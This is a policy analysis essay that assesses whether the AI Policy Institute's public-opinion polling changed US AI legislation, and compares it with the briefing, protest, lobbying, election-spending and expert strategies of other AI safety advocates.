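AIPI correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would matter more to voters as it spread, but it can hardly claim that its polls caused the rise. It had been publishing them for three years when the share choosing AI nearly doubled in about two months, so something more recent must have caused most of the increase. Jain expected this sort of jump and compared AI with abortion. Voters had long opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, but polls did not show how badly ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. On that view, polls taken before a shock are a poor guide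 to how voters will behave after one.

Reporters sometimes equate wide public support with pressure on lawmakers. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* suggested, based on a survey of battleground voters, that lawmakers would face increasing pressure to back AI legislation.

### What lawmakers have done

SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models, was the closest real case to the New Mexico experiment because it involved a single bill, several polls about it and a decision due within weeks. The legislature passed the bill, and voters backed it even in the poll that AIPI designed with an opponent of the bill. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and applied to them whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

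Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill. Technology companies and leading Democrats opposed it, and term limits prevented him from running for governor again. His veto shows that a large lead in the polls was not enough to sway a politician who had little to lose in his own state. The polls may still have helped the bill in the legislature, where nobody measured their effect. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

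In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans had put into a budget bill. This vote looks better for AIPI's strategy, since removing the moratorium was also the popular position. But Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the measure, which would have denied states that regulated AI access to $500 million in federal funding. Republican senators whose own governors objected had a reason to vote against it regardless of the polls.

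The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Once it was sure to fail, senators had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Ted Cruz, its leading champion, voted to remove it. The final count doesn't show why a few Republicans turned against it earlier, which matters more. Defeating the moratorium was also easier than passing the federal regulation AIPI wants, because senators only had to leave state laws alone, whereas regulation requires a majority to agree on what the rules should be.

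By December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three major proposals described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

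Most Republican voters in AIPI's June poll wanted mandatory government review of AI models. If learning this were enough to move Republican lawmakers, more than one would presumably have backed the draft by now, though it can still gain supporters.

The November 2026 midterms tested the electoral part of AIPI's reasoning more directly. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates of both parties did campaign on AI, but they talked about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The election therefore gave few incumbents reason to think they would lose their seats for ignoring catastrophic risk.

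Lawmakers may have learned that opposing the AI industry is safe. Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. This is more consistent with polls giving lawmakers permission to act than with polls pressuring them to act. But if Congress passes a law in 2027, the change of majority will be a bigger reason than any shift in the views of returning members.

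### AIPI's claim to credit

In its funding appeal, the AI Policy Institute says that at the start of 2025 hardly anyone in or around Congress talked about AGI, superintelligence or losing control of AI. It counts over 30 members who have since publicly discussed these subjects without dismissing them, and claims "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift". Thirty members are just under 6% of Congress. The appeal does not name them, and "non-dismissive" is broad enough to include a member who wants America to build superintelligence first.

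AIPI's main example is Mark Beall's testimony to Congress in June 2025 about AGI and loss of control, which it calls an inflection point. It quotes Transformer's remark that lawmakers at the hearing showed an awareness "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". Beall may well have contributed to that awareness, but committees choose their witnesses, so his invitation shows that somebody in Congress was already interested. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also testified at the hearing, and lawmakers had reason to listen to someone whose company was building the technology.

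The testimony is also weak evidence for polling in particular, because Beall was telling lawmakers about AI, not about their voters. If the hearing was the turning point, the credit belongs to AIPI's briefings and its sister lobbying organization, and AIPI might have achieved as much without any surveys. AIPI reports that it delivered its polls to senior policymakers in both parties and that they were "well received", but this is weak evidence of influence because congressional staff are polite to most people who bring them data.

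Other groups were using the same argument. The Center for AI Policy's *When polling is ahead of politicians* applied it to AI safety legislation, using a survey by KPMG and the University of Queensland. Pew, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC also publish figures on public worry about AI much like AIPI's, so a member of Congress could have learned the public mood elsewhere. AIPI adds questions about particular safety policies and regularly takes the answers to congressional offices. AI was also improving quickly, which gave members a reason to discuss AGI whether or not anyone lobbied them.

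AIPI knows which offices it briefed and when, which could help separate these causes. It could publish the list of 30 members with the dates of each member's first public remark on AGI and AIPI's first meeting with their office. If the remarks tended to follow the meetings, and similar members whom AIPI had not met stayed silent, its claim would be much stronger. Some doubt would remain, because members who are already curious are more likely to accept a meeting.

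Random assignment would remove that doubt. AIPI could poll 40 districts separately, then brief 20 randomly chosen offices before a bill gathers co-sponsors and the other 20 afterwards. It could then count co-sponsors in each group and ask aides in all 40 offices to estimate their constituents' support. That would test both whether lawmakers misjudge opinion on AI and whether correcting them changes what they do. With 20 offices in each group, the experiment could detect only a large effect. Aides might also pass the results to colleagues in the other group, which Coppock tried and failed to measure in New Mexico.

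An easier check would be to search public speeches and hearing transcripts for AIPI's figures and record who cited them, on what bill and whether that member had taken the same position before. Offices also use polls privately, so finding few citations would not prove that the polls had no effect. A list of members who changed position and gave AIPI's numbers as a reason would be better evidence than anything in the funding appeal.

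## How does this strategy compare with those of other AI safety advocates?

AIPI uses polls to show politicians that a majority of the public already supports regulating AI. Most other groups that want regulation try to change things like what legislators believe about AI, how much the public cares, or who wins elections.

| Strategy | Whom it tries to move | Means | What must be true for it to work |
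|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | Politicians and their staff | Evidence of what voters want | Politicians misjudge voters and will act once corrected |
| Direct briefing | Individual legislators | Private meetings about the danger | Legislators lack information, and enough of them can move a government |
| Public campaigns | Voters | Protests, open letters, advertising | People who hear the warning will press politicians |
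| Lobbying and election spending | Incumbents and candidates | Meetings, donations, advertisements | Money changes results, or politicians fear that it will |
| Expert policy work | Officials who draft rules | Research and advice | Officials already want to act but lack workable proposals |

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, talks to legislators about AI and leaves their voters largely out of it. It began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about three staff held more than 160 meetings over the next sixteen months, and 125 parliamentarians signed a statement. The statement cites expert warnings of extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and asks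 for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support ControlAI when they met it went on to sign.

Members of a community that works with ControlAI wrote the post, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. But the total is easy to check, because ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* links to a list of the supporters, whereas AIPI has not named the 30 members of Congress it says have begun discussing superintelligence. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, also put the number at more than 125.

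The signatures have not yet led to a law. About 46 of the signatories were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence, and the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. ControlAI had drafted the bill, but a backbencher introduced it, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Ministers matter more than backbenchers, and the industry has met them far more often. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI for the industry and its allies, and about one for ControlAI.

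ControlAI also helps citizens write to their representatives. Its British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures, though they may have made some offices more willing to grant a meeting. By these figures, meetings persuade far more legislators than emails do.

ControlAI's briefings for legislators are close to what Mark Beall does for AIPI and AIPN when he briefs Congress on AGI, and they don't depend on polls. Briefings and polls could still help each other. If a briefing convinces a legislator that superintelligence is dangerous, a poll may then convince them that it is politically safe to say so. In the United States, though, ControlAI has had little more than one full-time employee on this work. That employee and colleagues briefed 18 members of Congress in about nine months.

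### Protests and open letters

PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, tries to build a mass movement. Its largest march up to then, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, reached a far bigger audience in March 2023 with an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most advanced models for at least six months.

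The letter got wide press coverage but seems to have left most of the public unmoved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" after the letter or after later warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The paper admits that searches are a crude measure of concern, and an open letter can influence politicians without prompting searches. The institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have since testified to the Canadian Parliament, in a series of hearings that *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) attributes to ControlAI's work.

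AIPI's strategy doesn't require anyone to protest. But its 2023 plan relied on AI being an important issue to the public, and polling can't make it one, so events or another group's campaign will have to.

### Lobbying and election money

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington for AI safeguards. He also co-founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman who appears on AIPN's 2025 lobbying registration. Public First Action works with three super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is about twenty times AIPI's base budget for the year.

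Its main opponent, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. The two networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network defeated its target without getting a friendlier candidate.

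In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so party explains these results better than either network's money.

Election spending can still influence politicians who only fear it. Carson promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", which is AIPI's idea of giving politicians permission, backed by campaign money. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Public First would also pay for surveys of conservatives, alongside more than $7 million in advertisements for Republicans who favour AI rules. But Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, and Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting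 policies that suit itself. AIPI's polls would be easier to dismiss if an AI company had paid for them.

### Expert work out of public view

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that Peter Wildeford co-founded before joining AIPI, researches policy questions such as how to enforce export controls on AI chips. Such work can succeed without voters' attention if an official wants to act and needs to know how. Gage writes that one faction, the "Pragmatists", "shape bill text, not campaigns", a description that fits this work. Outsiders will find the work hard to evaluate because officials seldom say whose memo they used, and there is no equivalent of ControlAI's list of signatures.

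AIPI needs this sort of expertise more than one would think from its polls. A poll can show that voters want safety tests before release, but someone drafting a law can't use it to work out which models to test, what counts as failing, or who should run the tests.

### Leicht's case against raising salience

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that public campaigns on AI may do harm if they succeed. He expects that once voters care about AI, politicians will follow wider political moods, such as anger at large companies or anxiety about the economy. Many advocates assume that politicians will instead follow the public's views on AI policy.

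Leicht reasons that it is hard to see what AI is doing. Once voters worry about AI and jobs, they will blame it for unemployment whatever the cause, while the dangers he takes most seriously, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, may give little visible warning. Politicians then fit the issue to causes they already have. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing opponent of corporate power, comes to advocate a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley extends his criticism of big technology companies to AI companies. Whether their proposals advance depends on how voters feel about the economy and those politicians, which AI policy experts don't control.

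Leicht thinks this is most dangerous where a policy has to be precise and a clumsy version could be worse than none. His examples are international treaties and frontier safety rules, which cover the most advanced models. Heavy-handed rules might lead companies to use their best systems only in-house, where the public has less influence over them. He wants industry and its critics to settle such questions quietly, and to spend their political money on persuading politicians to campaign on something else. For issues that are bound to become salient, he advises preparing good proposals early so that politicians can adopt them.

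Leicht concedes that salience is useful for stopping a bill, because its opponents don't have to agree on an alternative. The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people who expect AI to cause human extinction, and it began to divide once the debate turned to what to do instead. He also accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, can't pass without public backing. He admits that his plan postpones the public's say, and that this troubles him, but argues that it is acceptable for elected representatives to try to work out a solution first and let voters judge it afterwards.

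The obvious reply to Leicht is that AI companies will spend heavily to avoid regulation and won't compromise until the public forces them to. Leicht calls this a rational reaction. He mostly answers by warning the companies that refusing moderate rules now invites harsher ones later. He adds that supporters of regulation have their own money and access, unlike the small charities that fought the tobacco industry. The Manhattan primary supports the reply. The law Bores helped write requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, which is not a populist demand, and Leading the Future still spent $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress.

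Members of Congress have so far proposed both kinds of bill. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Their bill is about as blunt as the legislation Leicht feared. The three main regulatory proposals, by contrast, rely on evaluations and a new regulator. It may also be too late for a quiet strategy. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Asking about the two together probably inflated the figure, but candidates will still pay attention to it.

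Only part of this argument applies to AIPI. Few voters read a poll release, and learning that most people want safety standards doesn't make anyone care about them more. AIPI's forced-choice questions might even discourage crude legislation, since respondents preferred standards to a ban. But Leicht also observes that politicians often make an issue salient by choosing to talk about it. AIPI gives candidates a reason to do that when it publishes lopsided results from battleground districts. It also openly uses its media work to raise public awareness.

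The polls could help Leicht's own plan, though. Companies will compromise early only if they believe something worse is coming, and a survey is a cheap way to show them this without starting a mass campaign.

### Jobs and children, or loss of control?

Trippenbach and colleagues share Leicht's doubts about building a popular movement on the risk of extinction, but they conclude that advocates should campaign on harms that affect people more directly. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

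Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least between wordings. Existential risk scored lowest overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced, though it did not test these explanations on AI.

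The ranking is relative, so it can't show how many people any message would move, and nobody in the test had to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Still, a theme that ranks below the others in nearly every group is a poor choice for a mass campaign.

AIPI chose it anyway. This is less of a mistake for a pollster than for a protest movement, because AIPI needs people to agree with a statement about losing control of AI, as most did, whereas a protest movement needs them to act. ControlAI's results also suggest that extinction can be discussed productively in a private meeting with a legislator, where there is time to explain it and answer objections. AIPI's turn towards national security may have helped it with Republicans, since messages about weapons of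 mass destruction did moderately well in the test, chiefly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The test counts against AIPI's older hope that voters would punish politicians for ignoring catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues would instead use anger over a more immediate harm to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. A campaign over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that it might just as easily lead only to age limits for chatbots. Opposition to data centres has had this kind of narrow success over a concrete harm. In November voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but refusing a building permit does not make AI models easier to control.
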